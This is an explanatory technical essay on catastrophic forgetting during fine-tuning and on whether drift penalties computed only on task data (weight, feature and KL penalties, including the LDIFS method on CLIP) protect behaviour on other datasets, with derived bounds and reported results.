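# Does constraining a model on its fine-tuning data preserve its behaviour on other data?

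## Fine-tuning, forgetting and the data on which a constraint is measured

Fine-tuning continues the training of a neural network on a much smaller dataset, usually for a single task. It starts from the parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, also called weights) produced by earlier training on a large, general dataset. The network normally gets better at the task but often gets worse at other things. The literature calls this effect catastrophic forgetting, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) traces it back at least to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. The pre-trained model is the network before the fine-tuning in question, including any earlier training to follow instructions or behave safely. Forgetting is any loss of performance, relative to that model, on data outside the fine-tuning task.

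One remedy for forgetting is to add a penalty to the training loss that grows as the model departs from its pre-trained version. To measure the departure, an engineer usually has to choose some inputs, run both versions on them and compare the results.

CLIP is an image-recognition model that OpenAI published in 2021. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned it on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs in ten categories of landscape, and then tested it on other datasets, including GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model better at classifying satellite photographs but made it worse at classifying traffic signs. A penalty meant to protect its performance on traffic signs could be computed on the satellite photographs alone, or the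 network could also process other images during training. Mukhoti and colleagues concluded that the satellite photographs can be enough. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models*, argued for using outside images.

### CLIP and two ways of testing it

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both encoders on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step compared every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs by cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point the same way. It then adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity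 of the true pairs and lower that of all the false ones. A network's features are the vectors it computes from an input, at its last layer or at earlier ones.

This training lets CLIP classify images without any examples from the target dataset. One writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a stop sign", encodes all the sentences, and picks the class whose vector is closest to that of the image. The share of correct answers is the zero-shot accuracy. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP performs poorly on both EuroSAT and GTSRB, which is why one would fine-tune it on such data. Zheng and colleagues measured its accuracy on EuroSAT as 54.9% zero-shot and 98.9% after fine-tuning.

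A linear probe tests the image encoder without the text encoder. It trains a new linear classifier on the frozen encoder's features for a dataset's labelled training images, then measures the classifier's accuracy on held-out images. Radford and colleagues preferred this test to full fine-tuning because a linear classifier has little flexibility to make up for poor features.

A toy example shows how the two measures can come apart. Let features have two coordinates, and let images of stop signs sit at (1, 0) and images of yield signs at (0, 1), with the two class names encoded at the same points. Now let fine-tuning swap the coordinates of every image and leave the text encoder alone. Each stop sign now matches the words for a yield sign, so zero-shot accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. A new linear classifier still separates the two groups perfectly. For this reason Mukhoti and colleagues measure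 forgetting on a dataset $D$ as the change in linear probe accuracy $A_{LP}$ between the pre-trained encoder $f_{\theta_0}$ and the fine-tuned encoder $f_\theta$:

$$\Delta_{LP}(D) = A_{LP}(f_\theta, D) - A_{LP}(f_{\theta_0}, D)$$

A negative $\Delta_{LP}$ means forgetting. The measure is lenient because it would be zero after the swap, even though the model would then be useless to a user who classifies by class names.

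The same example shows that drift can occur without forgetting. Drift is how far the fine-tuned model's features or outputs have moved from the pre-trained model's on a given set of inputs. Here every image's features have moved by a squared distance of 2, but the probe is as accurate as before. Forgetting can also occur with little drift, because a small movement across a classifier's boundary is enough to change its answer.

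### Weights, features and outputs

Write $\theta$ for the current parameters and $\theta_0$ for the pre-trained ones. The methods at issue all minimise a loss of the form

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta, \theta_0)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of departing from the pre-trained model and $R$ measures the departure.

The simplest $R$ compares the parameters themselves. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, call it L2-SP, for "starting point":

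$$R_{\text{weights}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

They also worked out what it does when the task loss is approximately quadratic near its minimum $\theta^*$. Along a direction $i$ in which the task loss has curvature $h_i$ (an eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives), the penalised solution is

$$\tilde\theta_i = \frac{h_i}{h_i + \lambda}\,\theta^*_i + \frac{\lambda}{h_i + \lambda}\,\theta_{0,i}$$

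With $\lambda = 1$, parameters move nine tenths of the way to the task's optimum if the curvature is 9, and don't move at all if it is zero. The weight penalty therefore keeps parameters that the task doesn't determine at their starting values, without using any information about what they do on other data.

Its weakness is that distance between parameters is a poor guide to distance between behaviours. A network that multiplies its input by 1 and then by 4 computes the same thing as one that multiplies by 4 and then by 1, yet the squared distance between their parameters is 18. Mukhoti and colleagues make this point in favour of comparing features. If $\phi_\theta(x)$ stands for the features of input $x$, the feature penalty over $n$ inputs is

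$$R_{\text{features}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\phi_\theta(x_i) - \phi_{\theta_0}(x_i)\|^2$$

A third option is to compare outputs. Training one model to match the outputs of another is called distillation, and here the model to match is the network's own earlier version. When the output is a set of probabilities, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For old probabilities $p$ and new probabilities $q$ over the possible answers $j$,

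$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities agree and positive otherwise. If the old model gave three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the new one gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.085 (with natural logarithms). Some papers use cross-entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \log q_j$, which differs from the KL divergence only by a term that does not depend on the new model, so the two train the network identically. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the penalty averages the divergence over positions in a text. An output penalty lets the network rearrange its features as long as the final probabilities stay the same. CLIP's probabilities depend on the candidate sentences, so using an output penalty with CLIP requires choosing texts as well as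 images.

### Task data and reference data

The formulas for the feature and output penalties allow the inputs $x_i$ to be either task data, which are the examples used for fine-tuning, or reference data, which come from outside the task and serve only to preserve the model's original behaviour. Reference data may come from the original pre-training set or from another source, and these penalties need no labels for them because the pre-trained model supplies the targets.

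L2-SP needs neither kind of data. It requires a stored copy of the old parameters, and Li and colleagues estimated that it adds less than 1% to the computation in a training step for ResNet-101, a standard image network. It can also reduce forgetting substantially. The researchers fine-tuned networks on new image tasks, put the original classification layer back, and retested them on the original task. After training on 120 breeds of dog with ordinary weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, accuracy on ImageNet (a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes) dropped by 14.1 percentage points from 76.7%. With L2-SP it dropped by 4.7 points. For a network pre-trained on scenes and fine-tuned on indoor scenes, the drop was 24.1 points with weight decay and 5.3 with L2-SP. A variant that weights each parameter by its estimated importance to the original task does need inputs from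 that task, and across four experiments it reduced the drop by only another 0.4 to 0.6 points. To be worth using, reference data therefore has to work better than a penalty that uses no data, as well as one that uses the fine-tuning data.

Using reference data has problems of its own, most obviously that the data may be unavailable. CLIP's pre-training set is private, and Zheng and colleagues add that it would be too large to load anyway. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, likewise describe language models' pre-training data as "often massive, proprietary, or unavailable". To get around this, *A Deafening Silence* (2026) and *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) both propose changes to the optimiser that need no old data. *Model-Dowser* (2026) notes that for large multimodal models even the pre-training distribution is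 often unknown. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes an exception. It adapts Nemotron 3 Super, a language model whose post-training data is public, so some of that data could be mixed back in.

A smaller drawback of reference examples is that they require extra computation. Fine-tuning already runs the task examples through the network, so a penalty on them reuses those passes, whereas reference examples need passes of their own.

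Someone also has to choose the reference data, and a bad choice can do harm. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and tracked its accuracy on science and general-knowledge questions. Llama's pre-training text is not public, so they substituted text from another model's training set. A KL penalty on this text removed almost all of the forgetting. Ordinary next-token training on the same text caused more forgetting than using no reference data, which they suggest may be because the model had to learn another unfamiliar distribution. Under the KL penalty, text generated by the model worked as well as the substitute. Such text is still reference data, since it comes from outside the task, but nobody has to obtain it from a third party. Image encoders like CLIP cannot generate their own inputs, and Zheng and colleagues list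 the need for a reference dataset as a limitation of their method.

### Learning without Forgetting

The idea of constraining a network on task data alone goes back to *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016), which presents a method for adding new abilities to an image classifier when the data behind its existing abilities is lost, proprietary or too cumbersome to reuse. The method first runs the original network on every image of the new task and records its probabilities for the old classes. A network trained on scenes still divides its probability among kitchens, forests and other scenes when shown a sparrow, and that division carries information about the old classifier. The method then adds an output layer for the new classes and trains that layer alone for a while. Finally, it trains the whole network on two losses at once, one for the correct new labels and a distillation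 loss for agreement with the recorded probabilities.

The distillation loss first takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives small probabilities more influence. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become roughly 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. This detail mattered little, and other measures of agreement did nearly as well.

Li and Hoiem acknowledged that images from the new task may be a poor sample of the old task's domain, and their results show how much this can matter. The table gives the percentage points of old-task accuracy lost under plain fine-tuning, under their method, and under joint training, which mixes the old task's images and labels back in. AlexNet and VGG are image networks of the period.

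| Old task → new task | Fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → everyday objects (AlexNet) | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Scenes → bird species (AlexNet) | 8.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet → handwritten digits (AlexNet) | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet → bird species (VGG) | 18.1 | 8.2 | 0.2 |

Li and Hoiem's method of matching outputs beat plain fine-tuning in every row of the table. Where the new images resembled the old ones, it came within a point of joint training. On handwritten digits, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs, it recovered less than a third of the accuracy that fine-tuning lost, while joint training recovered nearly all of it. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of having the old task's images, because joint training also used their correct labels. Li and Hoiem also tested a weight penalty on two pairs of tasks, and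 it did worse than matching outputs. They suggest that many small changes in parameters can add up to a large change in outputs.

Researchers disagreed from the start about whether the new task's data is enough to preserve a model's behaviour on old tasks. Li and Hoiem discuss A-LTM, a nearly identical method that another group developed independently. That group concluded that the original data is necessary. Li and Hoiem attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of tasks, since the A-LTM experiments went from small old datasets to large new ones, while theirs went from large to small. As a possible extension, they suggest keeping a set of unlabelled images to represent the old tasks. They also leave open how to bound a network's performance on the old task when its outputs have been preserved only on a sample from a different distribution.

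## What a penalty on task data can guarantee about other data

The bound that Li and Hoiem lacked can be stated exactly for a single linear layer, and parts of it also hold for deeper networks.

### The variance ratio

Let the features of an input $x$ be $Wx$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights, and let fine-tuning change $W$ to $W + D$. The features of $x$ then move by $Dx$, and the average drift on a dataset is

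$$\mathbb{E}\|Dx\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(D S D^\top), \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. $S$ is the second-moment matrix of the inputs. For any direction $u$ (a vector of length 1), $u^\top S u$ is the mean square of the inputs' components along $u$. If the inputs average to zero, this is their variance along $u$, and "variance" is a convenient name for it even when they don't.

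Each row $d$ of $D$ contributes $d^\top S d$ to the drift. If the other dataset's variance is at most $\rho$ times the task data's in every direction, then each row contributes at most $\rho$ times as much drift there, and so

$$\text{drift}_{\text{other}} \le \rho \cdot \text{drift}_{\text{task}}, \qquad \rho = \max_u \frac{u^\top S_{\text{other}}\, u}{u^\top S_{\text{task}}\, u}$$

The constant in the bound cannot be smaller, because a change whose rows all point along the worst direction reaches the bound. Suppose that along one direction the task inputs have a variance of 0.01 and the other inputs have a variance of 1. A change of 0.5 along that direction produces a drift of 0.5² × 0.01 = 0.0025 on the task data and 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 on the other data, which is 100 times as much.

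The same ratio appears in reinforcement learning, where *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) uses it to bound the error of an estimate fitted to one set of recorded decisions and applied to another. Researchers in that field call the underlying property coverage. Here it means how well the task data test the directions that matter on other data. *A Tutorial* (2025) illustrates it with two clouds of points, one spread in all directions and one gathered around a line. The second cloud barely tests the direction perpendicular to the line.

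The ratio limits the damage for a given drift on the task data. Extending the L2-SP formula to feature penalties also shows how far each penalty lets the weights move. Suppose the task's optimum lies at a distance of 1 from the pre-trained weights along some direction in which the task inputs have variance $s$. With a squared-error loss, a movement of $\delta$ leaves a task error of $s(1-\delta)^2$. A penalty adds $\lambda m \delta^2$, where $m$ is $s$ for a feature penalty on task data, the reference inputs' variance for a feature penalty on reference data, and 1 for a weight penalty. The sum is smallest at

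$$\delta = \frac{s}{s + \lambda m}$$

Let $\lambda = 1$. All three penalties halve the movement in the direction where the task data and the other data both have a variance of 1. The penalty on task data also only halves it in the direction from the example above, because $s$ cancels. A penalty on the other data cuts the movement in that direction to about 0.01, which reduces the drift on the other data from 0.25 to about 0.0001. But the model then learns almost nothing of the task along that direction. Its task error falls only from 0.01 to 0.0098, compared with 0.0025 under the penalty on task data. A weight penalty does as well here as a penalty on the other data, but only because the other data vary equally in both directions.

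### Directions absent from the task data

If the other inputs have a component along some direction and the task inputs have none, $\rho$ is infinite. A feature penalty on the task data is then zero for any change along that direction, however large. Whether such a change occurs depends on the training algorithm.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that plain gradient descent on a linear network leaves the features unchanged in any direction perpendicular to every training input. Their network computes $v^\top B x$, where $B$ is the feature matrix and $v$ is the final layer, or head. The gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is a sum of multiples of $v x^\top$, one for each training input $x$. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $x^\top u = 0$, so $Bu$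 keeps its pre-trained value throughout training. The gradient of the feature penalty, $2 D S_{\text{task}}$, also leaves $Bu$ unchanged, because its rows are combinations of task inputs. Under plain gradient descent from the pre-trained weights, the maximum in $\rho$ therefore only needs to cover directions in the span of the task inputs. The task variance is never zero in those directions, so the bound becomes finite.

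The bound can still be very large if the task variance is small in some direction, but gradient descent moves slowly in that direction. If each step closes 10% of the remaining distance in a direction with variance 1, it closes 0.1% in a direction with variance 0.01. After 100 steps, gradient descent has covered nearly all of the distance in the first direction and 9.5% in the second. A short fine-tuning run therefore changes the model little in low-variance directions even without a penalty, but the change grows as the run gets longer.

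A model's behaviour can change even when fine-tuning preserves its features in unseen directions, because most inputs mix seen and unseen directions. Suppose the pre-trained feature is $x_1 + x_2$, and fine-tuning on inputs along the first axis turns it into $2x_1 + x_2$. For the input (1, −1.5), the feature changes from −0.5 to 0.5, so the prediction of a classifier with a threshold at zero changes too.

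Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion. Their main theorem concerns a single task whose test inputs differ from its training inputs. Under mild conditions, fine-tuning with a randomly initialised head leaves a positive error on inputs outside the training directions throughout training, even if the pre-trained features were perfect. In experiments with ten such shifts, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy on the shifted data and a linear probe 66.2%. On the training distributions, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% and the probe 82.9%. A probe doesn't change the features, so these tasks needed very little feature change. Training the head first and then the whole network gave the best averages, 85.7% on the training distributions and 68.9% on the shifted data, because the features need to change less when the head is already good.

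Kumar and colleagues also measured how far features moved in a deep network. They fine-tuned it to recognise 17 kinds of animal from some subtypes, such as black bears, and tested it on others, such as polar bears. Features moved by an average distance of 0.0188 on the training distribution and 0.0167 on the unseen subtypes. Features therefore moved 89% as far on the unseen subtypes, a small difference in the direction that the linear theory predicts. Training the head first reduced the two distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009 without any penalty.

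### Deep layers and Adam

The linear argument fails in deep networks partly because a layer's gradients are built from the activations that reach it, and these overlap more than the original inputs do. For example, the inputs (1, −1) and (1, 1) are perpendicular, but a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are not perpendicular. Training the next layer on one therefore changes its response to the other. Bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, are a more extreme case because every input shares them.

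The argument can fail even in a linear layer, depending on the optimiser. Adam, a standard choice for fine-tuning, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of that parameter's gradient size. If every task input is a multiple of (1, 0.1), plain gradient steps are also multiples of (1, 0.1) and leave the response to the perpendicular input (0.1, −1) unchanged. Adam's first step is roughly a multiple of (1, 1), so it changes that response by about 0.9 times the step size. A feature penalty on the task inputs does not reverse this change because it is zero along the perpendicular direction, whereas a weight penalty would pull the parameters back.

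Chauhan and Shah (2026) point out in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* that Adam leaves a parameter unchanged if its gradient is always exactly zero. This holds only without weight decay, which acts on every parameter even when its gradient is zero. Adam can also still change the weights along a direction that combines several parameters, even if the gradient along that direction is always zero.

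### Datasets that do not overlap

There is also a bound that makes no assumption about the network. Let $d(x)$ be the squared distance by which fine-tuning moves the features of input $x$, and let $p_{\text{task}}$ and $p_{\text{other}}$ be the probability densities of the two datasets. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}[d(x)] \le \max_x \frac{p_{\text{other}}(x)}{p_{\text{task}}(x)} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}[d(x)]$$

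If one kind of image makes up 2% of the task data and 10% of the other data, and no other kind's share rises by a larger factor, the ratio is 5. If the other data contain anything that never occurs in the task data, the ratio is infinite. Satellite photographs include no close-ups of traffic signs, so the bound permits any amount of drift on the signs. Mukhoti and colleagues' conclusion that constraining a model on satellite photographs can be enough must therefore rest on how networks generalise between different inputs.

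The variance ratio accounts for a simple form of such generalisation. Suppose the task inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each half of the time, and every input in the other data is (0.6, 0.8). The datasets share no inputs, so the density ratio is infinite, but the variance ratio is only 2. The variance ratio is smaller because its bound has to hold only for linear functions of the input, while the density bound has to hold for every function. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (2026) proves, for reinforcement learning, that coverage measured by feature directions is never worse than coverage measured by densities.

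Adding reference data from the protected distribution makes the density ratio finite. If these data make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the penalty's inputs, the density of the protected distribution is at most $1/\alpha$ times that of the mixture. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) uses this bound to handle infinite ratios. For example, if 10% of the inputs are traffic signs, drift on traffic signs is at most ten times the drift on the mixture. Reference data from a third distribution don't give this guarantee, and how much they help with traffic signs again depends on the directions they cover.

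### Shared features in deep networks

For small changes, a deep network behaves like a linear one in its parameters. If fine-tuning changes the parameters by $\delta$, the outputs (or features) on input $x$ move by approximately $J(x)\delta$, where the Jacobian $J(x)$ lists the derivative of each output with respect to each parameter. The drift on a dataset is then a quadratic form in the weight change:

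$$\text{drift} \approx \delta^\top G\, \delta, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[J(x)^\top J(x)]$$

The variance-ratio bound holds with $G$ in place of $S$, and its directions are now combinations of all the network's parameters. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026) derives the corresponding formula for forgetting, which is exact if only a linear head changes. It also relates drift to forgetting without approximation. If the old model fitted the old data perfectly, the increase in squared-error loss on those data is half the drift of the model's outputs on them. For predicted probabilities, the corresponding quantity is a KL divergence. If the old model's fit was imperfect, there is an additional term that can be negative, so some drift may be an improvement.

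The Jacobians also show how training on one input affects another. Take a gradient step of size $\eta$ on a task input $x_t$ whose outputs are wrong by $r$. It changes the parameters by $-\eta J(x_t)^\top r$, and therefore changes the outputs on another input $x_o$ by

$$-\eta\, J(x_o)\, J(x_t)^\top r$$

The product of the two Jacobians is called the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the network's outputs on both inputs depend on the same parameters in similar ways, for instance because both inputs pass through the same edge detectors. A step that improves the network on satellite photographs then also changes its response to traffic signs. The gradient of a penalty on satellite photographs affects that response through the same product, so a penalty on one dataset can reduce drift on another. If the product is zero, neither the task nor the penalty affects the response to traffic signs.

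Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, use this kernel to predict drift on old data before training on the new task begins. Let $K_{on}$ be the kernel between old and new inputs, $K_{nn}$ the kernel among new inputs, $r$ the initial errors on the new task and $\lambda$ the strength of a weight penalty. Their prediction is

$$\Delta f_{\text{old}} = -K_{on}\,(K_{nn} + \lambda I)^{-1}\, r$$

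The formula is exact for a linear head on frozen features and a local approximation otherwise. If we replace the weight penalty in the derivation with an output penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the new task's data, and the new examples are not redundant, the penalty divides the change in outputs by $1 + \lambda$ on both the new and the old data, so it preserves old behaviour exactly to the extent that it stops the model from learning the new task.

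A feature penalty can conflict less with fitting the task. A task usually determines only a few combinations of features, and the head can do part of the fitting. The small gap between linear probing and fine-tuning in Kumar and colleagues' experiments suggests this. Penalising feature movement favours solutions that fit the task by changing the head rather than the features.

Preserving behaviour on old data may require constraining only a few directions in the model's output space. On small image benchmarks, Hidekel and Raviv found that one to six directions accounted for 50–90% of the drift on old data. They then penalised drift along these directions on stored examples from earlier tasks. In a sequence of five digit-recognition tasks with one shared output layer, this reduced the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks from 99.6 to 11.3 percentage points. A weight penalty scaled by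 each parameter's estimated importance left the loss at 99.5 points. The result supports using reference data, although the data here came from the old tasks themselves. It also suggests that a small reference set could be enough if it covers the right directions.

A KL penalty on task data can also have an advantage over a weight penalty. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) analyses language models that learn new facts about some subjects and lose old facts about others. A KL penalty on the training subjects also reduces drift on held-out subjects, because the model represents both in similar ways. A weight penalty limits the size of the change regardless of that overlap, so it does not specifically protect the facts most at risk.

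### Where the local account fails

All of this assumes that the Jacobians hardly change during fine-tuning, a condition called lazy training. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) treats forgetting in this regime as the first term of a series and calculates a correction for networks whose features change, but the correction is valid only while the change is small. Störk reports that in deeper networks the correlation between actual forgetting and the forgetting predicted from fixed curvature falls to about 0.4. Averaging the curvature along the path from the old weights to the new ones corrects the formula, but computing that average requires the final weights.

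*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a nonlinear network in which groups of neurons have each learned the feature for one task. Fine-tuning on one task can make another group's neurons switch to that task's feature and lose their own. This happens when the two features are more alike than random directions would be, which in a 100-dimensional space means a cosine similarity of roughly 0.1 or more. The paper's theorem covers fine-tuning without a penalty. If this pattern holds generally, it is mildly encouraging for penalties on task data, because the abilities at greatest risk would be those that share directions with the task.

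Training on new data can cause forgetting through shared parameters even when the old and new datasets have nothing in common. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies a generative model that produces old-style outputs with probability $\beta$ and new-style outputs otherwise. Ordinary training on new examples alone drives $\beta$ to zero, however well the model had learned the old style. If $\beta$ starts at 0.5, the probability of each new example at most doubles, so its log-probability rises by at most 0.69, while that of each old example falls without limit. A penalty on changes in the log-probabilities of new examples would therefore stay small even as the old behaviour disappeared. A KL penalty over all possible outputs would reflect the loss, because it includes outputs that the new data never contain. Mixing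 a fraction of old examples into the training data makes $\beta$ settle at that fraction.

### Subliminal learning as an analogy

An experiment in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) shows how strongly training on one kind of input can affect behaviour on another. It is informative here because, as with a penalty on task data, one network is trained to match another on inputs unrelated to the behaviour of interest. However, the experiment did not test forgetting, and its student network moves towards a trained teacher, whereas a penalty keeps a network near its own starting point.

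The teacher is a small network with ten outputs for the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. It learns to classify digits through the ten outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did, and trains only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of pure noise. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports 100 runs of this experiment, in which the students classified digits with an average accuracy of 55%, against 10% for guessing. The effect depends on the shared initial weights. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a version in which accuracy was 75.2% with the same initial weights and 9.5% with different ones.

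Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher is one small enough step away from the starting weights it shares with a student, then a small step of training the student to match the teacher on any inputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away. This is because, in the local approximation, if the two sets of weights differ by $g$, the gradient of the matching loss is $J^\top J g$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights. The inner product of this gradient with $g$ is $\|Jg\|^2$, which cannot be negative. The same algebra applies to a penalty on drift, with $g$ as the difference from the pre-trained weights.

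However, closer weights do not ensure closer behaviour on every input. For example, if the weights of two linear models differ by (1, −3), using gradient descent to train one to match the other on the input (1, 1) changes the difference to (2, −2). The squared distance between the weights falls from 10 to 8, but the gap between the models' outputs on the input (1, 0) grows from 1 to 2.

In the digit experiment, Kitkana and Arora removed, at each step, any component of the student's update that would also have improved its digit classification. The student matched the teacher on noise as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%. A student can therefore match its teacher on one set of inputs and have none of the teacher's skill on another. The skill normally transfers because of the path gradient descent takes, and the effect at each step is tiny, with an average cosine similarity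 of 0.0075 between the matching gradient and the digit gradient.

The transfer also requires the two networks to stay close. Chauhan and Shah trained teachers with different learning rates. At a rate of 0.0003, the teacher reached 94.3% on digits and its student 54.3%. At 0.01, the teacher was about as accurate, at 94.8%, but it had moved much further from the shared starting point, and its student scored 10.4%. A drift penalty applied from the first step of fine-tuning meets this requirement at first, because the distance is then zero. It may stop constraining behaviour on other data if fine-tuning moves the model far from its starting point.

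Students picked up more of the teacher's behaviour from broad inputs than from narrow ones. Li, Ying and colleagues found that the student learned more about digits from random noise than from real images of digits, which they attribute to noise exercising more directions in the network. They saw a similar pattern in the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave a teacher copy a preference for cats, had it respond to prompts of one kind, and fine-tuned a student copy on the responses. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 90.8% of the time after training on responses to random numbers, 63.1% after gibberish and 34.3% after medical questions, compared with 3.2% for an unbiased model. The prompts also changed what the teacher wrote, so breadth of input may not explain the whole difference. Even training on responses to the medical questions, which most resemble the data of a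 narrow fine-tuning task, substantially affected an unrelated behaviour.

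## The feature penalty on CLIP, tested on ten tasks without outside data

Theory doesn't settle whether a penalty computed on satellite photographs can protect a network's response to traffic signs. Mukhoti and colleagues provide the main experimental evidence that it can. They study "concept forgetting", which is much the same as catastrophic forgetting. They use a separate name because nobody can retest CLIP on its private training data or list everything it learned from them. Researchers can only test the model on other datasets, so a finding of no forgetting applies only to the datasets they choose.

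Mukhoti and colleagues first compared six existing ways of fine-tuning CLIP. Methods that moved the model further from its pre-trained version, in weights or in features, caused more forgetting. The weight penalty L2-SP caused the least. Under L2-SP, the features moved away from their original values early in training and then came partway back, both on the task images and on other datasets. This led them to penalise the movement of features directly, in a method they called LDIFS, short for "$\ell_2$ distance in feature space".

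### How LDIFS works

Most of the experiments use ViT-B/32, one of several versions of CLIP's image encoder. It cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 squares and represents each square by a vector of 768 numbers, called a token. A fiftieth token, the class token, collects information about the whole picture. Each layer of the network updates all 50 tokens.

LDIFS adds four steps to ordinary training on the task images:

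1. Run the images through the encoder being trained and through a frozen copy of the pre-trained encoder.
2. At five points spaced evenly through each encoder, string the 50 tokens together into one vector of 38,400 numbers and divide it by its length.
3. At each of the five points, take the squared distance between the two encoders' vectors, and add up the five results.
4. Average over the images, multiply by a weight $\lambda$, and add the result to the classification loss.

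If $u_l^{\theta}(x)$ is the normalised vector at point $l$, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{l=1}^{5}\left\|u_l^{\theta}(x_i) - u_l^{\theta_0}(x_i)\right\|^2$$

Because every vector has length 1, the squared distance at one point equals $2 - 2c$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The penalty therefore depends only on the direction of the features, not their overall size. Mukhoti and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10, which is fairly strict. If the cosine similarity drops to 0.99 at all five points, a rotation of about eight degrees, the penalty is 10 × 5 × 0.02 = 1. For comparison, a classifier that gives all ten EuroSAT classes the same probability has a classification loss of about 2.3.

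Mukhoti and colleagues chose the penalty's weight from seven values between 0.01 and 100, using accuracy on held-out images from the fine-tuning task. A weight of 10 generally worked best, and they used it for every result. Training and tuning therefore used no outside images. But this procedure measures accuracy on the task but not forgetting, so it would have selected a much weaker penalty if that had scored best, even if that penalty did little to prevent forgetting. They list this as a limitation and don't say when the selected weight might be a poor one.

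The new classification layer can start from the encoded class names or from a linear probe trained on the task first, as in Kumar and colleagues' two-stage method. Fine-tuning with LDIFS or the weight penalty generally caused less forgetting when the layer started from the probe.

### Results on ten tasks

The ten tasks are:

- Cars, photographs of 196 classes of car
- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, small pictures of animals, vehicles and other things in 10 and 100 classes
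- DTD, textures
- EuroSAT, satellite photographs
- GTSRB, traffic signs
- MNIST, handwritten digits
- RESISC45, aerial and satellite scenes in 45 classes
- SVHN, digits from photographs of house numbers
- ImageNet

Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on each task with the six existing methods and two versions of LDIFS, then measured the change in linear probe accuracy on the other datasets. The averages cover eight other datasets, or seven when the task was ImageNet.

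The second and third columns below give probe accuracy on the fine-tuning task before and after fine-tuning with LDIFS. The last three give the average change on the other datasets, in percentage points. Plain fine-tuning initialises the classifier from class names, while the weight penalty and LDIFS initialise it from a probe.

| Task | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy with LDIFS (%) | Others: plain | Others: weight penalty | Others: LDIFS |
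|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 80.80 | 85.26 | −1.56 | +0.47 | −0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.92 | 97.24 | −1.60 | +1.16 | +1.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.62 | 88.99 | −0.96 | +1.03 | +0.86 |
| DTD | 72.08 | 75.27 | −3.01 | +0.01 | +0.53 |
| EuroSAT | 95.56 | 98.22 | −5.72 | −0.85 | +1.32 |
| GTSRB | 86.70 | 97.81 | −5.90 | +1.18 | +1.27 |
| MNIST | 98.65 | 99.52 | −8.76 | +1.49 | +2.64 |
| RESISC45 | 91.86 | 95.13 | −3.79 | +0.66 | +0.90 |
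| SVHN | 65.47 | 96.95 | −11.12 | −2.11 | −0.29 |
| ImageNet | – | 82.21 | −1.26 | −0.10 | +0.35 |

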